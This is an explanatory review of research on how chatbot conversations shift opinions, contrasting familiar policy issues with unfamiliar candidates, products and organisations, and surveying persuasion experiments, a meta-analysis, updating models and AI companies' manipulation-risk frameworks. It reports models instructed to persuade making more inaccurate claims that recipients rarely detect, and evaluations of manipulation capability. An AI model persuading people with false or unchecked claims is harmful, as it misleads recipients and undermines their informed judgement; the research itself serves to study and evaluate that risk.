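# How AI shapes opinions about unfamiliar people, products and organisations

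## What counts as an unfamiliar target, and the two claims about it

Research on AI persuasion studies how much text from a language model, usually in a chatbot conversation, changes what people think. Many of the experiments concern public issues on which adults have had years to form a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, for instance, covers housing, immigration and economic policy. Someone who has wanted lower immigration for twenty years brings old arguments, perhaps loyalty to a party, and memories of similar quarrels to a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that argues the other way. When the same person asks the chatbot about Maria Keller, a name on the town council ballot, or about a supplement that a colleague mentioned, they have no settled view to defend. Results from the immigration conversation may or may not carry over to these questions.

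### Attitudes, and how they begin

The thing that someone judges, whether a person, a product, an organisation or a policy, is the target. The person whose opinion a message may change is the recipient. (Everyday English often uses "target" for the person a persuader is working on. Attitude researchers use it for the thing under judgement.)

An attitude is a recipient's overall evaluation of a target. According to *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter that reviews the field (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), the evaluation is overall because it sums up whatever the person believes, feels and remembers about the target. It is an evaluation because it has a direction: favourable, unfavourable, neutral or mixed. That makes an attitude different from a belief. "Keller used to run the bus company" is a belief, while "Keller would be good for the town" expresses an attitude. A chatbot could teach someone a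 dozen facts about Keller without changing their attitude.

Eagly and Chaiken, whose definition of attitude is a standard one in psychology, also separate the inner tendency to favour or disfavour something from the responses that express it. A mark on a rating scale is a response, and researchers can usually treat it as a fair sign of the tendency behind it. With an unfamiliar target, however, the person may not have formed that tendency yet.

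Attitude formation means arriving at an evaluation of a target one had not evaluated before. Attitude change means moving an existing evaluation. The two can be hard to tell apart in a real conversation. Suppose the chatbot's first reply makes Keller sound competent and its third, within two minutes, mentions a lawsuit. The first reply probably forms an attitude. By the third, the recipient already has one, so the lawsuit changes it. Tormala and Rucker call the division a false dichotomy. They argue that the same psychological processes can drive both, and they point out that experiments on attitude change have often used invented objects about which nobody could have had a prior attitude. They allow that pure formation would be a special case, in which the person starts with no information or associations.

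If they are right, the first encounter involves no special mental process, and Keller and immigration differ only in degree. Most of that difference is in attitude strength, which means how well an attitude lasts and resists persuasion, and how much it affects thought and behaviour. Tormala and Rucker distinguish strength from the features that tend to predict it, such as how certain people feel, how much they know and how quickly the attitude comes to mind. They compare a liking for a woman called Susan with mild approval of a new workplace rule on weekend community service. Both attitudes are favourable, but the liking for Susan rests on many consistent associations, including first-hand experience, while approval of the rule rests on a few mixed ones.

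Strength is also different from extremity, which is distance from neutral. Someone can be very enthusiastic about a new product, know that their enthusiasm is based on little information, and stay open to changing their mind. So a message could change a recipient's rating a lot and still leave them with a weak attitude.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

An unfamiliar target is one the recipient has little or no specific information about. A voter may never have seen Keller's name, may have seen it on a poster, may know one fact about Keller, or may have met Keller once at a school fair. Experimenters can invent a target so that recipients know almost nothing about it, but in most cases outside the laboratory the recipient has at least a little information.

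Even an invented target belongs to a kind. The voter who knows nothing about Keller may know the party, and has met politicians of that party before. The shopper who has never heard of the supplement knows it is a supplement, and may think supplements are mostly a waste of money. An expectation based on the target's kind is called a category prior. It is part of the recipient's prior, which is everything the recipient believes about the target before the message arrives and how firmly they believe it. Tormala and Rucker describe the simplest form of this habit, in which people judge a novel object by its similarity to objects they have learned to like or dislike.

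So people can already have opinions about an unfamiliar target. A shopper who distrusts the supplement industry has a firm prior about a pill they first heard of this morning. The reverse also happens. Many people know the name of a long-serving senator but could not say whether they approve of them. Familiarity (how much specific information someone has) and firmness (how strongly someone leans) usually rise together, but an experiment that varies one does not necessarily vary the other.

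### Answers made up on the spot

Survey researchers encountered unfamiliar targets long before chatbots existed, because people answer questions about things they have never heard of. Such an answer is called a non-attitude, or pseudo-opinion. It looks like an attitude in the data, but the respondent had none and produced the answer on the spot.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many respondents were in effect flipping a mental coin. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he had followed the same people over several years and seen individuals switch sides while the overall totals hardly changed. The rival account, imputed meaning, grew out of a survey question about an obscure piece of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act. This account holds that respondents make an educated guess about what the unknown thing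 is, then give a sensible opinion of what they guessed. In the terms used above, they answer from a category prior.

The two accounts imply different things about a chatbot's influence. If a recipient first rated Keller at random, the conversation forms an attitude where there was none. If the recipient based that rating on Keller's party, the conversation acts on an existing judgement, and the result looks much more like change. Andersen and colleagues tried to tell the accounts apart by asking German adults about organisations, including six fabricated ones such as a "World Space Agency" and a "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", and timing the replies. They argue that low effort explains pseudo-opinions in online surveys better than careful guessing does, partly because there is no interviewer to impress. This matters for AI persuasion because many of those experiments are also run online. Low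 effort includes answering at random, but also habits such as agreeing with whatever is put forward or picking the middle of the scale.

How much of public opinion consists of non-attitudes remains in dispute. Freeder, Lenz and Turney report that researchers agree survey answers are unstable but disagree about whether the instability is real or an artefact of measurement. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations as the main cause. They define instability as the share of people who answer the same two-option question differently on two occasions when nothing relevant has changed, so 0 means everyone was consistent and 0.5 is what coin flips would produce. They attribute much of the instability to randomness inherent in human choice, which would exist even when people have real preferences and the question is good. But their case against non-attitudes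 concerns major issues, and they grant that everyone lacks preferences or knowledge about some things. An unknown council candidate is a good example, so Converse's idea seems safer for unfamiliar targets than for the national controversies where it began.

Asking a question can also create the opinion it is meant to measure. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* raises this worry about polls on the USA Patriot Act, a real law that most of the public knew little about, because respondents without information search the question for cues. *The Psychology of Public Opinion* distinguishes opinionation (whether someone has an opinion at all) from the opinion's direction (for or against). A chatbot could affect either. A scale with no "don't know" option measures only direction, and it records one even for people who have no opinion.

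### How experiments measure persuasion

A persuasion experiment randomly assigns people either to get a persuasive message or to be in a control group that doesn't get it. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, mood and everything else, so the message very probably caused any later difference between them. The control group often does a similar task without the persuasion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, some participants had a non-political conversation with the AI, which helps separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of simply chatting with an AI. Argyle et al. (2025) also compared several kinds of AI-written persuasion with a control group.

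Many experiments add a pre-post design: they ask for the opinion before and after the message and score the difference. The estimate of the effect is then

effect = (after − before, message group) − (after − before, control group)

Suppose 400 people in two groups rate Keller from 0 (very unfavourable) to 100 (very favourable), and both groups average 50 at the start. The message group talks with a chatbot that praises Keller, and its average rises to 62. The control group talks with the chatbot about cooking, and its average rises to 52, perhaps because people like a name slightly more when they see it again. The effect is the message group's 12-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise, or 10 points.

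Researchers report such effects in different units. For yes-or-no choices, they use percentage points. If 45% of the message group would vote for Keller and 38% of the control group would, the effect is 7 percentage points (an increase of about 18%, not 7%). For ratings, they often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. If ratings of Keller have a standard deviation of 20, the 10-point effect is 0.5 standard deviations.

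It can also mislead when we compare unfamiliar targets with familiar ones. People disagree a great deal about immigration, so suppose the standard deviation there is 30. A chatbot that moves immigration ratings by the same 10 points then has an effect of only 0.33 standard deviations. The effect on Keller looks 50% larger, although both ratings moved by the same amount. Room on the scale causes a similar problem, because a recipient who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, while one who starts at 50 can rise by 50. People who don't know a target tend to have more room because they often choose the middle of the scale when they have no opinion.

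Midpoint ratings are a weakness of pre-post designs for unfamiliar targets. A person who rates Keller at 50 may have thought about him and be neutral, may see good and bad in equal measure, or may have no attitude at all, and a pre-post design treats a later rise as attitude change in every case. For people who had no attitude at the start, the "before" rating doesn't reflect one, so the experiment has measured attitude formation.

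### Two claims, and a separate question about AI

People who worry about chatbots and unfamiliar targets often conflate two claims. The claim about movement is that the same message shifts opinions further when the target is unfamiliar. The claim about correction is that once a message has formed an opinion of an unfamiliar target, that opinion is harder to undo with later information than it would be if the target were familiar.

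The rationale for the movement claim is that new information counts for more when there is little old information to weigh against it, an idea that models of belief updating make precise. The claim also fits the traditional view that weak attitudes change more easily, although *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the subject, notes that some persuasion techniques might work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. The claim needs the words "the same message" because a chatbot that gives three new facts about Keller and three already familiar ones about immigration has not provided equal amounts of new information.

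The correction claim needs more of an argument, because the rationale for the movement claim seems to count against it. If a recipient's opinion of Keller moved easily because it was weak, it should move back easily too. Correction would be harder only if something made the new opinion persist, and Tormala and Rucker describe two things that might. People often forget much of the information behind an attitude but keep the attitude, so a later correction may address a fact that the recipient no longer remembers relying on. In some cases, uncertain people also prefer information that agrees with them, as a way of becoming more certain. Only evidence can settle whether such effects outweigh the ordinary weakness of a new attitude, and the answer may depend on the kind of correction. New evidence that points the other way ("Keller lost the lawsuit") is different from a retraction, a statement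 that the earlier information was false or irrelevant ("there was no lawsuit"). Retractions have been studied in their own line of experiments.

Either claim can be true without the other. In the invented cases below, a chatbot's message moves opinion by some number of points, and a correction follows. The researcher then compares recipients with people who never saw the message and finds that part of the effect remains.

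| Invented case | Keller: moved by | Keller: remains | Immigration: moved by | Immigration: remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the movement claim holds | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the correction claim holds | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Keller moves further, and equal shares remain | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The correction removed half of the effect in both cases. More points remain for Keller than for immigration in the bottom row only because the initial shift was larger, so the difference doesn't show that opinions of Keller are harder to correct. The correction claim should therefore be tested by the share of the effect that remains. The number of points still matters, because a voter who stays 5 points too favourable to Keller may vote accordingly.

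Neither claim is specific to AI, since both could hold for a leaflet, a neighbour or a newspaper column. Testing whether an AI conversation adds to the effect requires an information-matched control, a comparison group that gets the same facts without the conversation. If people who read a one-page leaflet about Keller end at 62, as the chatbot's users did, the facts account for the whole change and the conversation added nothing. If they end at 55, the conversation contributed 7 of the 10 points, through the chatbot's tone, its answers to follow-up questions or the trust people place in it. A control group that talked about cooking cannot separate these possibilities, because its members learned nothing about Keller.

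## What AI persuasion tests now ask people about

Three sets of experiments and a meta-analysis from 2025 and 2026 cover much of the recent evidence on how persuasive chatbots are. They give a fair picture of what researchers ask people to judge, and of whether researchers record how well those people know the subject.

### The targets are mostly policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. They then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no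 persuasive conversation.

For the first ten issues, the researchers took statements from YouGov polls and kept ones with moderate public support, so that ratings had room to move. For the rest, they scraped 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove any that played no part in current British politics, would mean little outside Britain, or named an individual person. They added 360 positions that GPT-4o wrote on subjects such as public sector pay and mortgage rates, then removed some of the combined list by hand. The three filters are sensible for a study of national politics, but they remove many unfamiliar targets before the experiment starts. Maria Keller's council race would have failed all three. Some unfamiliar targets must have remained, though, because people can't know all 707 issues equally well.

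A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 recipients, who weren't told which kind of partner they had. Three of the four experiments used ten UK policy positions, which elite debaters had voted for as the ones they expected to argue best. The fourth asked people to donate to an organisation, Save the Children, but it is one of the best-known charities in Britain.

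*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 participants but only two American issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. In the second experiment, the question about participants' views did not allow a neutral answer, so even someone with no opinion on tuition had to pick a side. The chatbot then argued against the side they had picked.

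The meta-analysis covers the widest range of subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Six concern politics, four health, one propaganda and one a quiz. Quiz questions may well be about things people don't know, but a quiz answer is a belief rather than an attitude, and the quiz researchers measured how often people went along with the persuader.

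### How far opinions moved

In the 2025 experiments, the average persuasive condition moved opinion 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 15.2 points, though they also had more room to move. Chatting with the model moved people further than reading a 200-word text it wrote, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o (a 41% larger effect) and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5 (52%). However, this comparison doesn't control for the amount of information, since a nine-minute chat can hold more facts than 200 words.

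Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. On the best-fitting trend, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with increasingly skilled people. In the first two, AI moved opinion about 13.9 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, compared with 4.7 points for randomly recruited laypeople and 7.2 for roughly the top tenth from a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research and with prizes of up to £1,000 on offer. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their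 old conversations, they reached 9.7 points, though the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, professional canvassers moved opinion 6.9 points.

In the donation experiment, each recipient got a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to the control group. AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that AI persuasion can affect behaviour as well as ratings, although donating cost people at most £1. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar organisations, because most recipients presumably already knew what Save the Children was.

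Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising. On tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short advocacy video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9. The video figure comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples, because a technical fault left the study's own video blank. As with the 200-word text, the amounts of material differed. The video lasted at most a minute, and the median chatbot wrote 614 words. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok was the least, with much the same order on both issues.

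Hölbling and colleagues, by contrast, found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Their pooled estimate favoured AI by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). This doesn't contradict the later results, because the review's literature search ended in May 2025 and several of its comparisons used GPT-3. The I² was 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error.

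The type of AI model, the subject area and the format (conversation or single message) did not explain the variation in results when each was tested alone. Together they accounted for 82% of it, but the combined analysis fits five coefficients to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. They also coded message length, personalisation, where participants came from and how each study measured persuasion, but not how familiar the target was. Familiarity could explain some of the variation, but it can't be tested with this dataset, and 12 comparisons would be too few even if it had been coded.

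### More facts, or more new facts

The best-supported explanation for AI's persuasiveness is that chatbots supply a lot of information quickly. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points.

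The 2026 experiments tested this more directly. AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

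Chen and colleagues, however, gave half of their chatbots the same information prompt and found no benefit on average. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had a model rate the conversations, and opinion change was strongly related to urging people to take some action but almost unrelated to heavy use of sources and numbers. Those ratings are weaker evidence than the speed limit, because the strategies weren't assigned at random and a chatbot may only suggest action to someone who already seems receptive. But the speed limit isn't a clean test of information either, since it also made the AI slower and terser. The volume of information probably matters a great deal, but simply telling a chatbot to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

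These studies all count the claims a chatbot makes, but the movement claim depends on how many of them are new to the recipient. Someone chatting about the minimum wage may have heard many of the 37 claims before. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that people may simply treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, familiarity might matter much less. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

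In the 2025 experiments, the information prompt also lowered the share of accurate claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, from 78% to 62%. Recipients in the 2026 experiments seemed largely unable to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with recipients' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Those conversations were about national policy, where people can at least compare a claim with things they have read. They would probably do no better with claims about a company they had never heard of.

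### Months later

Part of the effect lasts. One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments re-rated their issues in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision about four and a half months later. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the chat.

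On these issues, AI persuasion mostly wore off. But people who discuss taxes or immigration with a chatbot keep meeting other arguments about those subjects for months afterwards, while someone who hears about Keller once may hear nothing more before election day. The follow-ups can't show whether the effect would then fade more slowly, or faster because there is so little to keep the opinion in mind.

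These tests don't examine correction either. All participants in the 2025 experiments received a debrief at the end, and some of the shift still remained a month later. But without a comparison group that received no debrief, there is no way to know what effect it had.

### How big the gap is

The table puts the same questions to each work. The familiarity entries are mostly guesses, for the simple reason that researchers rarely measured it.

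| Work | Target | Likely familiarity | Familiarity measured or varied? | Follow-up | Correction tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 707 UK political issues | Mostly high, some spread | Not varied; political knowledge and confidence recorded, for personalisation | One month | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policy experiments | 10 UK policy positions | Mostly high | Issue knowledge measured, not varied | 5–10 months | No |
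| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donation experiment | Save the Children | High | Prior support measured, not familiarity | About 4.5 months | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Minimum wage; in-state tuition | High for wages, less clear for tuition | No | None | No |
| Hölbling and colleagues | Politics, health, propaganda, a quiz | Mixed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

Research on AI persuasion covers more than political issues. Chen and colleagues discuss work by Lin et al. on AI persuasion in three elections, Google DeepMind has studied manipulation, and another experiment involved people shopping for eBooks. Some studies use little-known or invented targets. But none of the experiments in the table gave people the same kind of message about a familiar and an unfamiliar target and compared the results, and none tried to undo the persuasion afterwards.

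One result that comes close is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured how much recipients knew about their issue beforehand. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. This fits the movement claim only loosely, because the gap between the two kinds of persuader could widen even if less knowledgeable people moved no further overall. People who know less about an issue also differ from others in many ways that could affect persuasion. Knowing little about an issue such as rail policy is also very different from never having heard of it.

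### What companies and regulators do with such tests

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, and persuasion is no longer one of them. OpenAI said it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

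Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change looked like a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its list of research topics. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, however, told Fortune that terms of service could reasonably deal with malicious uses, and that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The experiments above partly support the second point. Researchers can measure persuasion, but the good studies need thousands of participants, and the 2026 one took about seven months to run.

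OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, as Constantin reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a model's cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements. The framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The framework covers four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the first three but none for manipulation, so the framework has no persuasion threshold that a model could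 cross. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a capability level for manipulation in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company said its new evaluations include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) also links its manipulation study to this level. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm can reasonably be expected as a result. Google still labels the level exploratory. The same update introduced lower, early-warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

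Neither company specifies what kind of target a persuasion test should use. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are political, such as election interference and influence operations. Google's "high stakes contexts" could include an unknown investment or an unknown candidate, but the definition doesn't require testers to try either. This may be partly because the frameworks address large-scale harm. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and a misleading chat about one council candidate would cause far less harm than that. Thousands of such chats, about thousands of obscure candidates and products, might together cause serious harm without any single incident that stands out.

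### The case for testing on political issues

Familiar issues are still worth using in these tests, most obviously because a system that could shift a country's views on immigration or taxes could affect elections and laws. That kind of influence is close to what OpenAI means by harmful manipulation.

Shared issues also make results easier to compare. Chen and colleagues could use an estimate from an earlier experiment in place of their missing minimum-wage video because that experiment had tested a similar ad in a nearly identical setting. Real issues also make it easier to check accuracy. The 2025 team used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Researchers could not do this for an invented supplement unless they first wrote a full set of facts about it.

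A more ambitious defence of testing on political issues is that settled opinions are harder to change. A chatbot that can persuade someone who has heard the arguments for twenty years can presumably also persuade someone who has heard none of them. The effects measured on political issues would then be a lower bound for unfamiliar people, products and organisations, and a cautious regulator could work with that.

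This is plausible, but it isn't clear that the opinions in these experiments were settled. Of the recipients who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after a conversation with the AI that typically lasted about 14 minutes. People with firm convictions don't usually switch sides that fast, so many of these recipients may have had only a loose view, or none before they were surveyed. If so, issue-based tests already measure a fair amount of attitude formation along with attitude change, in unknown proportions, and persuading people in them is easier than it appears.

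The lower-bound argument also assumes that the movement claim is true, because it depends on people with less information changing their opinions at least as much. It is irrelevant to the correction claim.

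## Why opinions about little-known candidates and policies move further

Opinions about little-known candidates and policies may move further for a simple arithmetical reason. Most of the evidence comes from research on elections, where voters often know far more about one candidate than another. Only some of that research involves AI.

### Averaging a message with an existing opinion

Statisticians have a standard way to combine an old estimate with a new one. They average the two and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. The same calculation can serve as a model of how people update their opinions. Suppose a recipient starts with a rating of μ (the Greek letter mu) and holds it with weight p, which is larger for firmer opinions. A message argues for a rating of m. The recipient gives it weight q, which is larger the more they trust the message and the more it adds to what they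 knew. The new opinion is the weighted average

new opinion = (p·μ + q·m) / (p + q)

and subtracting the old opinion gives the size of the move:

shift = (m − μ) · q / (p + q)

The shift in opinion is the distance between the message and the prior, multiplied by the message's share of the total weight. When the prior is weak, its weight p is small, so the message gets a large share.

Suppose a voter rates both a candidate, Maria Keller, and a cut in immigration at 50. A chatbot makes a case for each that would justify a rating of 80, and the voter gives each case a weight of 1. Because the voter knows almost nothing about Keller, their prior opinion of her also has a weight of 1, while their prior opinion on immigration has a weight of 9. Keller's rating rises by 30 × 1/2, or 15 points, and the rating of the immigration cut rises by 30 × 1/10, or 3 points.

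The message also makes each opinion firmer, because its weight is added to the prior's. The weights are now 2 for Keller and 10 for immigration. If a second message of the same weight then supports a rating of 20, the opinion of Keller moves by (20 − 65) × 1/3, or −15 points, and the opinion of immigration by (20 − 53) × 1/11, or −3 points, so both return to 50.

| | Keller | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
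| Weight of the prior | 1 | 9 |
| Rating before any message | 50 | 50 |
| After a message at 80 with weight 1 | 65 | 53 |
| After an opposing message at 20 with weight 1 | 50 | 50 |
| After a weaker opposing message instead (20, weight 0.5) | 56 | 51.4 |
| Share of the first shift that survives the weaker message | 40% | 48% |

The model therefore supports the movement claim but not the correction claim. If anything, the weaker reply in the table counts slightly against the correction claim. Keller's rating stays further from 50, but the reply reverses a larger share of its original shift, because both the first message and the reply count for more when the prior is weak. A retraction that the voter fully believed would remove the first message from the average, which would also return both ratings to 50. The model leaves out anything that might make a first opinion last. For instance, the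 order of the messages might matter, or a voter with a bad first impression of Keller might avoid hearing more about her.

In this model, unfamiliarity also wears off quickly. Three messages in a row at 80, each with a weight of 1, raise the opinion of Keller by 15, 5 and 2.5 points. They raise the opinion of immigration by 3, 2.5 and 2 points. By the third message the two targets respond almost equally, so a voter might stop being especially easy to move partway through a single chat. (This assumes that each message brings fresh information. Ten claims from one chatbot probably overlap, and the voter may reasonably count them as less than ten separate pieces of evidence.)

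A weakly held opinion can move less than a firm one if it starts closer to the message. A firm opponent of lower immigration who starts at 10 moves 7 points towards a message at 80. Someone who already rates Keller at 70, with a prior weight of 1, moves only 5 points towards a message also at 80. A researcher who compared only the raw shifts would wrongly conclude that the firmer opinion was easier to change.

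The weight of the message matters as much as the weight of the prior. An argument the recipient has heard many times is already part of the prior, so hearing it again should do very little. Distrust also lowers q. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who got the stronger of two treatments rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations. People can discount a chatbot in this way only if they suspect a slant, which is probably harder when they know nothing about the person it describes.

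Nobody can observe p, q or m directly, so a researcher free to choose all three could fit the model to almost any result after the fact. The model can be properly tested only when there is independent reason to think that people hold one opinion more loosely than another.

### What a party label does

Voters often have a fairly strong prior about a candidate they have never heard of, because they know her party. Suppose the ballot gives Keller's party, and the voter has disliked that party for years. The category prior might then put Keller at 20 with a weight of 9. The chatbot's message at 80 would move the rating by 6 points, to 26. Without the party label, it would have moved the rating by 15 points, from 50 to 65. A voter who likes the party might start at 75 and move by half a point.

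Real campaigns show something similar. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies, covering mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and some advertising. In general elections, where candidates of different parties face each other, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they thought defensible was one in 175.

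The result held at every level of government, including minor offices whose candidates many voters presumably know very little about. This suggests that a lack of specific information isn't enough to make people persuadable. But campaigns did have clear effects in primaries, where a party chooses its own candidate, and on ballot measures, where voters approve or reject a proposal directly. In both cases, voters can't use party labels on the ballot to tell which side is theirs.

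The new studies make this contrast more convincing because one organisation, Working America, did all the canvassing. It recruited voters into online surveys with dozens of questions, so that they wouldn't connect the surveys with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on those voters' doors and had either a persuasive conversation or a placebo one, and follow-up surveys asked both groups about the candidates. The persuasive conversations had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election, but almost no effect in the last two months before the 2016 general election. The difference probably lies in the kind of election rather than in the canvassers' skill.

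Besides seeing party labels, voters in a general election have heard both sides from the news by the end of the campaign. Kalla and Broockman give weight to both explanations. They cite primaries as evidence that competition alone doesn't cancel persuasion, since nearly all the primaries and ballot measures they examined were competitive too.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions to their overall finding of zero effect. Campaigns could persuade voters when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on identifying the voters who would care. Contact long before election day also shifted opinions by about 3.2 percentage points on average when researchers asked people straight afterwards. That average excludes one noisy study that didn't fit the pattern. The same methods stopped working as the election approached.

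The updating model predicts this if voters learn about the candidates during a campaign and their priors become firmer. But the evidence counts against the correction claim, because the effect decayed in both of the earlier experiments that followed voters over time. Nobody tried to correct those early opinions, and voters may simply have drifted back to their party, but there is no sign that reaching voters first fixed their opinions in place.

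Kalla and Broockman also point out that someone who still knows nothing about a candidate after weeks of coverage has probably had the chance to learn and not taken it. A week before an election, a voter's ignorance may therefore reflect indifference more than openness. This doesn't apply to a person the voter first hears about through a chatbot, because the voter has had no earlier chance to learn about them.

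### Two candidates, one electorate

*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) is the most direct test in human persuasion of whether opinions move further when people know less about a candidate. It reports four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 US presidential election. Participants saw messages from a set of 291, some about Donald Trump and some about Joe Biden or other Democrats. Voters already knew more about Trump, who had been president for nearly four years.

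Messages about Biden had much larger effects than messages about Trump. They changed both how people rated the candidates and which one they said they would vote for, and some people moved away from their own party's nominee. Messages with more information were also more persuasive.

The design deals with several of the problems above. It compares opinions within one electorate and one election, and both men carried a party label, so differences in category priors can't easily explain the result. But Broockman and Kalla couldn't assign familiarity at random. Trump and Biden differed in many other ways, and people may have had unusually intense feelings about Trump regardless of how much they knew about him. Biden was also well known, having been vice president for eight years. The experiments show that opinions about a very famous man moved less than opinions about a slightly less familiar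 one. Applying that result to Keller requires some extrapolation, although in the direction the model would imply.

A rival explanation for results like these is that people with little knowledge move further because they can't argue back. In an influential account from 1992, the political scientist John Zaller separated receiving a message from accepting it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know enough to reject those that conflict with their outlook. People who don't follow politics accept more of the messages they receive, but they are partly protected by receiving fewer. An experiment removes this protection because it shows everyone the message. Dual-process theories in psychology lead to a similar prediction, since they hold that people who lack the knowledge or motivation to examine an argument rely on surface cues, such as how many arguments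 there are or how expert the source seems.

Both explanations predict that people who know less will change their opinions more, but for different reasons. In the updating model, a knowledgeable voter may believe a new criticism of Trump and still hardly change their overall view, because they already know so much else about him. In the counter-arguing model, the voter doesn't believe the criticism. Broockman and Kalla's results fit the updating model better. Voters who read criticism of Trump's record in a particular area had apparently accepted it, because they rated him worse in that area, but their overall opinion of him barely moved.

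The greater effect of informative messages also fits updating, but it is weaker evidence, since a message full of specifics may impress people who never weigh them. Broockman and Kalla call their interpretation "quasi-Bayesian" ("Bayesian" refers to the weighted updating described above). The "quasi" is needed because a strict Bayesian would discount most of what a campaign tells them, knowing that campaigns praise their own candidate whatever the facts are.

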